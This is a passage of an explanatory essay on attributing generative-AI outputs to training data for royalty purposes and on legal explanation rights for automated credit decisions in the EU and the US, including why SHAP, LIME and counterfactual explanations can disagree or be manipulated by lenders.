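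Deng and colleagues also simulated three ways of dividing the royalty for each output. If all of it went to the highest-scoring training excerpt, the best-paid 1 per cent of excerpts would receive 60 per cent of the money. Their share would be 2.6 per cent if the top 500 excerpts split each royalty equally, and 10.8 per cent if payments among those 500 fell with rank. All three simulations used the same influence scores. Deng and colleagues present the division rule as a setting that a platform can adjust, but the platform has its own interests, so copyright owners would presumably want a say.

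### Shapley royalty shares

Leave-one-out scores have a problem with works that duplicate one another. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, therefore propose to divide royalties by Shapley value. The developer trains a model on every possible combination of the owners' data. For a combination S and a generated image x, the value is

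v(S) = log p(x, trained on S) − log p(x, trained on none of the owners' data)

where p is the probability density that the model assigns to the image. The second model might train only on public-domain material. The developer calculates each owner's Shapley value from v, replaces negative values with zero and divides each value by the total, which gives the owner's share of the royalty.

In one experiment, the owners were four painters: Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. Four owners make 16 combinations, few enough to fine-tune an image generator on each. The painter whose style the image resembled got the largest share, and when a prompt asked for a blend of styles, those painters shared the credit. In a similar test on text, medical sources got the most credit for a medical abstract, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

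These results are plausible, but they mostly confirm what anyone would guess from the outputs. The image experiments started from Stable Diffusion, whose original training data almost certainly included famous paintings by all four artists. The shares therefore measure what the extra training added and leave out what the model had already learned from Van Gogh's work.

Another experiment shows a weakness in the last step. The four owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and Wang and colleagues asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL. The shares came out nearly equal, which they regard as a good result because no brand gets a disproportionate payment. But the shares always add up to 100 per cent, so each brand would get about a quarter of the owners' money for a logo that none of them had specifically helped to create, just as if all four had contributed heavily. Wang and colleagues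 acknowledge that once they convert the values into ratios, Shapley's requirement that the amounts add up to the whole loses its meaning.

The scheme is expected to work best with a handful of owners who each hold a large collection, because more owners mean more combinations to calculate. Calculating the shares for a random sample of sales and applying the average to all the income would save computation.

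### Dividing $600

Suppose the toy model from the first section earns $600 from its output of 5, and that the training examples A, B and C are works with different owners. A and B are identical and together account for 4 of the 5 points, while C accounts for 1. Three rules divide the money like this:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per work | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Shapley value | $240 | $240 | $120 |
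| Leave-one-out effect, scaled to total $600 | $0 | $0 | $600 |

Under the leave-one-out rule, the works behind four-fifths of the output earn nothing, only because they duplicate each other. If someone also duplicated C, every score would be zero and the rule could not divide the $600.

One argument for leave-one-out is that it roughly describes what a competitive market might pay. A developer who already has B gains nothing from A and has no reason to pay for it, so if the owners of A and B bargain separately, each can undercut the other until the price is close to zero. The result changes if they bargain together, for example through a collecting society, which licenses works on behalf of many owners. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 4, so the same rule gives them $480 and leaves C $120, which matches the Shapley shares.

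Wang and colleagues warn that an owner could profit under the Shapley rule by making copies. If A's owner registered two more copies under other names, four identical works would share the 4 points, and this owner would collect $360 instead of $240. Equal pay per work would also give the owner $360, for three of the five works.

The developer gets nothing in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a contributor without whom the data produces no value. In the toy model, the developer then gets $380, A and B get $80 each, and C gets $60. Without B, the developer would get $300 and A would get $240. Duplication therefore moves money from the owners to the developer, even under a rule that pays more for duplicate works than leave-one-out does.

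More accurate measurement would not settle which payment rule is fair. Streaming services know exactly which songs people play, yet they divide their income in different ways. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and one plays only artist X, 90 times, while the other plays only artist Y, ten times. Ignoring the companies' own cuts, Spotify's method pools the money and divides it by plays, so X gets $18 and Y gets $2. SoundCloud's method gives each subscriber's money to the artists that subscriber played, so X and Y get $10 each.

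The same is true of the $600. Equal pay rewards an owner for having a work in the training set, leave-one-out for having a work that the others can't replace, and the Shapley value for what the work adds on average. An expert can calculate all three amounts, but the parties or the law must decide which of these deserves payment.

### When no single work matters

In large models, leave-one-out scores may be close to zero for nearly everyone. Dai and Gifford tested this on image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), using a design that avoids retraining. They built each generator from several component models trained on different parts of the data, and averaged the components' predictions at every step of making an image. To remove a picture, they switched off every component trained on it. They described an earlier version of this approach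 in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

This works because each picture is assigned to a different set of components. Four components make six possible pairs, so six pictures can each have their own pair. Switching off one picture's pair leaves two components, and each of the other five pictures is assigned to at least one of them. The number of possible sets grows very quickly as components are added. Twenty components, with each picture assigned to ten, would be enough for 184,756 pictures.

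Switching off components also weakens the influence of other pictures. This should make the output change more, so it is unlikely to explain a small change.

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured what they call the counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest distance between y and y(−i), over all i

Here y is the original image, and y(−i) is the image the generator makes without unit i from the same prompt and random noise. A unit could be one picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. A small radius means no unit made much difference by itself.

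Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius followed an inverse power law, which means that each tenfold increase in the training data divides the radius by about the same number. They call this trend attribution decay. The law accounted for 85 per cent of the variation when they compared pixels, but only 59 per cent when they compared the images' content.

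In one example, a generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image that most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting. Removing all works by Robert Campin, one of the painting's two possible painters, from the training data changed the output considerably. Another generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left the image largely unchanged, so resemblance was a poor guide to influence there.

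The researchers tested whether the ensemble design had caused the decay by training 1,282 ordinary models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. For each set, they trained one model on all the pictures and one with each picture left out, and the radius again fell as the data grew. A single picture is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, which could also have explained the decay, so they ran another test in which they divided the data into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, and the decay persisted.

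This is strong evidence for a trend, but almost every image still changed at least slightly when some unit was removed. Dai and Gifford found images that stayed identical whichever unit they removed only in an experiment with purely black and white pixels, and there were 14 of them among 3,731. MIT's own account, *When AI art has no author* (2026), puts the finding more strongly, saying that the generated sample often does not change at all. Commercial generators may train on a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the study, so the conclusion about them is an extrapolation. Even these generators occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly.

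Nobody has yet shown the same decay in language models, and MIT describes the question as open. Dai and Gifford suspect the decay happens because the features a model needs occur many times in its data. If so, language models should show it too, since many texts share the same grammar and common facts. By the same reasoning, a distinctive passage that appears in only one novel should still be attributable.

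### Does it follow that nobody is owed anything?

Gifford asks how authors can get compensation if an output is not attributable to anything on the internet. An AI company could go further and argue that it owes nobody anything, since it could have left any one artist's work out of the training data and produced the same picture. This argument assumes that something cannot be responsible for a result if the result would be the same without it.

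Under that assumption, nothing in the training data would be responsible for 4 of the 5 points in the toy model, even though those 4 disappear when A and B are both removed. Dai and Gifford accept that a generated image is always attributable to the training set as a whole. Similarly, a warehouse that could lose any one of its thousand workers without missing a delivery still depends on its workers, and it would not set each worker's wage by what would happen if only that worker stayed home.

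Their finding doesn't show that artists have a right to payment either. The works' joint contribution is a reason to consider paying the owners as a group, but whether a company must do so depends on copyright law and any agreements it has made.

The finding also has less bearing on infringement than Dai and Gifford suggest. A claimant in a US copyright case has to establish "access", which means that the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability ostensibly refutes access, but a download log can prove that the defendant had it. In MIT's account, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes more modestly that courts will need other ways to assess copying if attribution fails for the models that matter.

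Attribution decay is a serious objection to paying individual artists royalties by leave-one-out effect. It also weakens one of Deng and colleagues' arguments for royalties, that underpaid musicians may withdraw their work and make the models worse. Losing one musician's work would barely affect a large model, though losing the work of ten thousand musicians at once might well do so noticeably.

Paying groups avoids some of this difficulty. *GUDA*, a 2026 method for image generators, estimates the effect of leaving out a group of training images, such as those in one style. It does this by briefly training an existing model further instead of retraining it from scratch. The owners would still have to decide who belongs to a group and how to divide the payment.

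Han and colleagues' work on music divides the problem another way, by separating influence on all outputs from influence on one. The part common to all outputs made up 11 to 40 per cent of the variation in scores with a simple gradient method, depending on the generator, and 2 to 4 per cent with TRAK. If royalties directly followed such scores, some of the money would keep going to the same works, whatever the service generated. The common part reflects at least some real influence, because removing the works that scored highest on it made the outputs in general less likely. Han and colleagues compare it to a general payment for training. The part specific to one output is a less reliable basis for a royalty, because changing how the outputs were grouped moved between 20 and 57 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring segments out of the top 50.

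### What the music industry's systems measure

Sony's research division has developed a system that estimates how much each training track influenced a generated song. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which relies on unlearning, or making a model forget selected material. According to Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026), the researchers make the model forget the generated song, then test how well it can still reconstruct each of 115,000 training tracks. The tracks whose reconstruction changes most get the highest scores. This assumes that influence runs equally in both directions, so that the tracks most affected by forgetting the song are the ones that most helped the model generate it. That is true of the influence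 formula but isn't guaranteed in a large network.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Sony could express a song's sources as, for example, 30 per cent Beatles and 10 per cent Queen. Complete Music Update notes that the research produced scores for tracks, not percentages for artists. Converting those scores into percentages requires a payout rule, which involves all the choices in the $600 example. If an AI company doesn't cooperate, Sony's technology compares the generated music with existing songs, which measures resemblance. In the research, methods with access to the model's internals and methods without it identified very different tracks as important.

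The calculation took about five hours on eight high-end processors for each generated song, which Complete Music Update estimates would cost roughly $250. A service that makes thousands of songs a day could not spend this on each one. It could instead use Wang and colleagues' idea of sampling, scoring 1,000 songs for $250,000 and applying the average to the rest. This would make attribution affordable for a large company, but an owner's payment would no longer depend on the particular songs people played.

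Choi and colleagues validated the method by trying different settings, measuring its consistency and comparing it with methods that do not estimate a counterfactual. A method can be consistent and still wrong, and none of these checks shows whether a model trained without the top-ranked tracks would have produced a different song. Retraining tests could show this, but *ARIA* describes them as computationally infeasible for large audio generators. In May 2026, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, another Sony AI team with some of the same members, wrote in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that current methods lack the reliability and robustness needed for real-world use.

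Two months later, the Canadian collecting society SOCAN, which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, announced a partnership with a company called Musical AI. According to SOCAN (2026), the company's technology assesses an output's links to recordings separately from its links to compositions. A payment system needs this distinction because a singer may own a share of a recording without having written the song. Music Business Worldwide reports that the software estimates what proportion of a generated track traces back to particular works, and that Musical AI compares its report to a split sheet, the document in which co-writers record their shares of a song.

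The comparison with split sheets makes the percentages look more settled than they are. A split sheet binds the co-writers who sign it, even if it doesn't match who wrote which bar, because they agreed to it. Unless the owners have accepted the method beforehand, a software estimate has to be justified by its accuracy. SOCAN's announcement includes no error rates or comparison with retrained models. The society has so far promised to explore "appropriate uses and guidelines" for the technology, and SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* calls the relationship exploratory. It would be premature to treat the partnership as evidence that the percentages are right.

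In September 2026 SOCAN also sued Suno, alleging that Suno streams outputs that replicate songs by SOCAN's members. For that claim, a court can compare the songs with the outputs and doesn't need to know what percentage of a track came from each work.

### Paying without measuring influence

The largest copyright settlement in US history used no influence scores. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries and keeping them was not. On 20 July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement for about 482,000 listed works, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). This comes to about $3,100 per work, usually rounded to $3,000. Legal fees, expenses and an administrative reserve take about $122 million, which leaves roughly $2,860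 per work before authors and publishers divide it.

Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement over pirated books pays the owners $3,000 because of how the company obtained and kept the books. The L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) opens by describing the books as ones Anthropic "used to train its AI", but Anthropic told the court that the pirated collections were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If this is correct, the pirated copies had no influence as training data on anything those models wrote, and the owners are still paid.

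An equal amount per work makes sense for such a claim, because Anthropic had pirated every book on the list, bestsellers and obscure monographs alike. The parties needed a list of works, evidence of the downloads and records of ownership. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. According to the settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70 per cent of each award.

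The $3,000 settles claims about past downloading and copying, and owners can still sue over infringing outputs or future conduct. It is not a market price for training on a book, and National Law Review notes that the settlement sets no universal price for AI training.

Licences produce prices, although the parties may keep them private. Warner has settled with Suno, and Universal with Udio, another music generator, in agreements that include licensing. The price depends on what the label could win in court, how much the service needs the catalogue and what other labels have accepted. A market for training licences also matters legally, because the court in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* counted harm to such a market against fair use. A label that receives a lump sum must still divide it among its artists, and Sony and Musical AI hope to sell their systems for this purpose. The label could instead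 pay the same amount for each track or follow existing streaming figures, which are easier to check than influence scores.

A levy would remove the need to negotiate with each owner. Han and colleagues summarise two versions that legal scholars have proposed: a general payment for training on copyrighted works, and a lump sum based on the AI provider's revenue. A levy fits the account in a briefing for the European Parliament (2025), which attributes each output to the cumulative influence of the training data and says it is not directly traceable to the original works. European authors' societies have made a more demanding proposal, that payment be due when a work has been used and has influenced an output. According to Han and colleagues, the discussions have not yet specified what would establish that influence.

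A levy's total can depend on revenue alone, but somebody still has to divide the proceeds. A 5 per cent levy on a service with $200 million in revenue would raise $10 million, or one dollar each for ten million recordings. With that many recordings, scoring a single generated song with Sony's method would cost $250, as much as the levy would pay for 250 recordings.

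## What must an explanation of an automated decision show?

Unlike a songwriter in a royalty scheme, who needs a number, a person refused a loan by a bank's software needs reasons, so that she can challenge the refusal or improve her chances next time. Whether input attribution can supply those reasons depends on what the law entitles her to know, which differs between Europe and the United States.

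### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. To explain the decision, the agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that contradicted the refusal by suggesting very good credit standing.

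A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula it used, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

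On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and, in the words of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used". Disclosing the algorithm or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. This is one possible form of explanation, and the GDPR doesn't oblige every company to use it.

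The GDPR lets people contest a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court reasoned that they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. An explanation must therefore describe the process that produced the refusal. If the Vienna court confirmed that the actual profiling had given a different result from the favourable score, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. Even an accurate attribution of the favourable score would not have helped CK, because that score didn't cause the refusal.

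The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company in this position must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't rule out access in advance for all trade secrets. A court's expert could therefore examine the real model even if the applicant receives only a short summary.

### Article 86 and its starting date

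Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also cover decisions that a person makes with the help of software. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

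Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. A fully automated refusal like CK's would therefore probably stay under the GDPR, and Article 86 would matter more when a bank employee decides after seeing a score.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. That postponement covers only parts of Chapter III (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

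A transitional rule seems to leave Article 86 of the AI Act with little effect for now. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the change to Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed duties begin, the Act now applies to its operators, including organisations that use it, such as banks, only if its design changes significantly from that date on. For credit scoring, that date is 2 December 2027, so the rule covers every system in use today. Read literally, it means that no private lender owes an Article 86 explanation yet, and a lender that keeps its old system unchanged may not owe one after 2027 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

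The text exempts operators from "this Regulation", apart from its prohibitions, and not just from Chapter III. Lawmakers may well have meant only to spare companies from redesigning old systems, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) also describes the exemption mainly in terms of product requirements such as conformity assessment. But unless a court reads the text more narrowly, someone whom a private lender refuses in December 2026 should rely on the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR too, but White & Case reported in August 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

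### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders must tell a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, as the trade association America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

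The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives more detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if she can't tell whether hers was too short. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

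An example in the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how exact a reason has to be. A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and steady income because it couldn't establish that the income would continue. The journal advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since the current income was sufficient, and against "immigration status", since the refusal wasn't based on it. It suggested something like "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

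The statute and the regulation still require specific reasons, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among them a 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a 2023 circular. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB had warned lenders that use AI not to pick a reason from its sample form unless the reason was specific and accurate. The CFPB didn't question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice, according to the NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but the three changes that Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant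 Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes don't affect the duty to give reasons.

### Scorecards and attribution

Many lenders use scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. The CFPB's commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 55 and an applicant gets 35:

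| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 24 |

The regulation permits comparing her with applicants who just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons give different main reasons. She is 10 points short of those who just passed on payment record and 5 on each of the others, so payment record is the main reason. When she is compared with all applicants, credit history comes first, because she is 14 points short on it, 12 on payment record and 4 on income.

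These shortfalls are a form of input attribution. If a missing factor is given the comparison group's average points, the Shapley value of each factor on a scorecard is exactly her shortfall with a minus sign. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) date the official interpretation that contains these methods to 1985, but say it isn't clear that firms use them. Explanation rights are usually paired with input attribution, and for scorecards in the United States that pairing works well.

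### The same scores from opposite rules

Models that don't just add points are harder to explain. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, an applicant with neither problem starts at 0. Adding either problem changes the outcome to 1, and then adding the other changes nothing. The Shapley value averages each problem's effect over both orders, so each gets 0.5.

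Correcting either problem alone would not reverse the refusal, although the applicant might reasonably conclude that dealing with the missed payment would get her halfway to a loan.

Suppose a second lender refuses only people who have both problems. Whichever problem is counted first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so averaging over the two orders again gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. But this lender would have approved her if she had corrected either problem.

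| | Lender refuses for either problem | Lender refuses only for both |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the missed payment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the short history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result if she corrects only the missed payment | Refused | Approved |
| Result if only her history is longer | Refused | Approved |

The Shapley values work for an American notice from the first lender. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that refuses automatically because of some factor has to disclose that factor and can't leave out a principal reason. Because the two problems have equal scores, the lender correctly names both. Occlusion, which removes one factor at a time, would score both at zero and suggest that there was nothing to disclose. The notice still wouldn't tell the applicant that she has to fix both problems, but American law doesn't require that.

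The European Court requires that people be able to understand the principles a company actually applied. The scores meet this requirement poorly, because the same two numbers fit opposite rules and so can't show which one was used. The first lender could instead write, "We refuse anyone who has missed a payment or whose credit history is shorter than two years." This is easier to understand than any attribution and states the whole rule. A lender whose model combines hundreds of factors can't summarise the model in one sentence, so it would have to choose some changes to the applicant's data and report what difference they make.

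### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to choose those changes. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. Ideally it alters as little as possible, so software searches for

x* = the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) = approval

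where x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model's decision and d measures the distance between the two versions. For the lender that refuses for either problem, the nearest alteration that works is to remove both. It would tell the applicant, "If you had not missed a payment and had a longer credit history, we would have approved your loan." This is close to the statement about varying the data that the Court of Justice suggested, and it avoids the false impression that the Shapley values give.

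If the lender refuses only applicants with both problems, there are two counterfactuals, because correcting either problem would have changed the decision. Which is nearer depends on how the software compares a missed payment with a year of credit history. Barocas and colleagues give an example in which an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months. To compare dollars with months, software often divides each change by how much that factor varies in the training data. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and time in a job by 12 months, the distances are 5,000/20,000 = 0.25 and 6/12 = 0.5, so the software recommends the higher income. If incomes varied by only $8,000, the first distance would be 0.625 and the software would recommend waiting. The recommendation would change even though the applicant, the lender's rule and the difficulty of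 getting a raise had all stayed the same.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that many counterfactuals are possible and suggest that several different ones will often be more informative than the nearest one. This gives the applicant a choice, but Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender that discloses enough of them will reveal its model. If it discloses only one, it has a lot of power over what she does next. For example, a bank that hopes to sell her a consolidation loan might recommend that she pay off her credit cards, when a small change in income would also have been enough.

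The advice may also fail when she follows it. If she gets the extra $5,000 by changing jobs, her time in her current job falls to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, her time in the job also increases, so a smaller raise might be enough. To give reliable advice, the lender needs to know how changes in her life affect several factors at once, and the credit model doesn't contain that information. Wachter and colleagues see part of this problem and suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career.

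Barocas and colleagues also warn that people usually assume the model will stay the same and that moving further in the recommended direction can't hurt an applicant's chances. But the lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies, and in some models, someone who would qualify with $5,000 more might not qualify with $10,000 more.

### Why applicants may still want the scores

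Barocas and colleagues give a good reason for lenders to keep providing attributions, even though counterfactuals come closer to what the Court of Justice suggested. A counterfactual shows an applicant the easiest way to reach the threshold, so she may never learn what counted most heavily against her.

Suppose an applicant lost 40 points for a bankruptcy and 5 for a modest income, and missed the pass mark by 2. The nearest counterfactual might be that the lender would have approved her if she had earned $1,000 more. This is true and useful, but it doesn't mention the bankruptcy. If the bankruptcy record belongs to somebody else with the same name, the explanation gives her no reason to check it. Even if the record is hers, she would want to know that it lowered her score before applying for a larger loan elsewhere.

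Telling a refused applicant which factors mattered most is also a matter of fairness, whether or not she can change them. Barocas and colleagues connect this with procedural justice, the idea that people deserve to know the grounds for a decision about them. They quote legislative history in which the drafters of the American law expected a refused applicant to learn "where and how" her credit status was deficient, for instance that she had recently changed jobs or was overextended. A ranked list of factors can show this without showing her how to get a loan.

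Attributions are therefore useful as a list of what to check and possibly dispute, if the lender hasn't manipulated them and another reasonable method would give a similar list. Applicants who want to reapply also need counterfactuals. A lender can easily provide both, since even in the bankruptcy example they would take only two sentences.

### Wrong data, human decisions and bad rules

Both methods take the applicant's data as given. If a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the Shapley value correctly shows that the record contributed to the refusal, and the counterfactual that a clean record would have helped. Neither shows that she paid on time, but a bank statement could. The Court of Justice treats the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. The GDPR's general right of access lets people check their data, and they can then have mistakes corrected. CK would need the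 data themselves as well as an account of how the agency used them.

An attribution also covers only the model, but a human may have made the decision. Under the CFPB's commentary, if an applicant passes the automated stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the software scored the same factors. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her after a further review, the commentary requires reasons from both stages. An attribution of the score would give the wrong reasons in the first case and only some of the required reasons in the second.

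Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role for similar reasons. To describe that role, a bank would need records of who saw the score, what else they considered and whether they could depart from it. If the bank's files showed that its officers followed the software's recommendation in 998 of 1,000 cases, that would be evidence that the human review was mostly a formality, though it could also mean that the recommendations were good.

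Colorado's law on automated decisions will let people with an adverse outcome request the personal data used in the decision, have errors corrected and ask for meaningful human review where this is commercially reasonable (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

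An accurate explanation can also describe a rule that the lender shouldn't be using. Wachter and colleagues note that counterfactual statements describe a system's internal model, which need not match reality. An explanation can show that an applicant was refused because of her short credit history, but not whether people with short histories are less likely to repay. The lender would need repayment records to justify that rule. The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to disclose an actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

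BEUC, an organisation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 should enable people to recognise discrimination, biased data or a lack of human oversight, and it calls for EU guidelines to that effect. BEUC is right that a right to complain is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong. But an explanation of one person's refusal, however good, can't reveal most of these problems.

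Suppose that 60 per cent of recent immigrants who apply for credit have a short credit history, compared with 10 per cent of other applicants, and a lender refuses everyone with a short history. Every applicant refused under this rule receives the same accurate explanation, "length of credit history", and only someone who compares the two groups will notice the difference. In the United States, such a comparison now has less legal force, because a July 2026 change to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a rule could be discriminatory because of its results alone.

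## Can feature attributions settle a disputed decision?

A loan applicant who only wants to do better next time can usually work with the reasons a lender gives her. If she sues, those reasons become evidence about a disputed fact, such as whether the lender's model counted her sex against her, and the lender that wrote them has a stake in the answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial situations like this from cooperative ones, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the explanation to be right.

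Much of the research concerns two methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes random variations of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, usually by filling in absent features with values from a reference dataset.

### Why the methods disagree

A lender can change a SHAP explanation by changing the reference data, which are the people it compares the applicant with. Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income in thousands of euros, plus 10 points for men, and a woman who earns €30,000 applies. Men and women both earn €40,000 on average. If the reference data are all applicants, half of them men, SHAP attributes −10 to income and −5 to sex. If the reference data are only women, income still gets −10 but sex gets 0. Both calculations are correct, but the second attributes nothing to sex even though the model scores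 women 10 points lower than men with the same income. Bordt and colleagues show a similar effect in a small dataset with two groups, where switching the reference data moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

LIME's results depend on how far its variations differ from the original input. If a lender approves anyone who earns over €30,000 and an applicant earns €28,000, variations within €1,000 of her income all lead to refusals, so income appears not to matter. With variations of up to €5,000, some lead to approvals, and income appears important.

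Correlated features cause further disagreement. An absent feature can be filled in from random applicants or only from matching ones, and the two choices can give different scores, as they did in the toy model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two choices agree only when the features are independent.

Methods also differ in how they treat features that act in combination. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a model containing the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is equally often 1 and −1. For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, a method that considers x1 alone gives it a score of 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel out. A method that removes x1 while x2 is present gives it 3, and the Shapley value is 1.5. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions, here x2 = 1 and x2 = −1, and explains each separately, after which all three methods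 give 3. This works well for understanding a model, but it could mislead in a discrimination case. If the software splits the data by sex, sex no longer varies within a region and its score there is zero, just as with the women-only reference data.

### How much they disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-one had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

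Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on fewer than a tenth of the top 11 places. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

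Some of this conflict is between methods that measure different quantities. The gradient and gradient times input, which disagreed strongly, are one such pair, as the example of the two investments showed. Gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, which measures something similar. An expert who first states which quantity is in dispute can therefore set aside some of the disagreement. But in 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either resolved conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

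Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence too. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods that agree closely can all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust in training, so a lender could train its model until the methods agreed and then cite that agreement as corroboration.

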